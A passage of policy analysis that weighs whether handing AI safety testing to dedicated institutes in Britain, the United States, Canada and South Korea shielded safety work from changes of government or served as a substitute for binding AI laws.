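None of these comparisons isolates the effect of delegation. Labour had been in office for seven months when Kyle renamed AISI, and Trump for less than five when Lutnick renamed the American institute. Both new governments were also changing policies that no institute ran, so a ministry doing its own testing would probably have received similar instructions. Carney had replaced Trudeau before Canada wrote its new strategy. Four research bodies in three countries are also too few to separate the effects of politics, money and legal form.

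Nobody can observe the same country at the same time without an institute, so the closest substitute may be to look at what happened to safety policies that governments did not delegate. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked an order from President Biden whose requirements included that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Canada's AI bill lapsed the same month. Britain has still not produced its promised law on frontier AI. The safety institutes in all three countries survived, and two of them received more money.

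Supporters could conclude that delegation protected safety work from changes of government. Critics could reply that the institutes survived because they were an easy substitute for binding rules, and that ministers would have felt more pressure to legislate without them. Both explanations fit all three countries. A third explanation is that testing and research survive because they cost companies little, whoever does them.

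South Korea and the European Union have both safety testers and binding laws, which complicates the critics' argument. Korea launched its institute in November 2024 and passed its AI Basic Act the following month, so an institute evidently does not prevent a government from legislating. But Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the institute opened, so we can learn little from this case about whether an institute makes a new law more or less likely.
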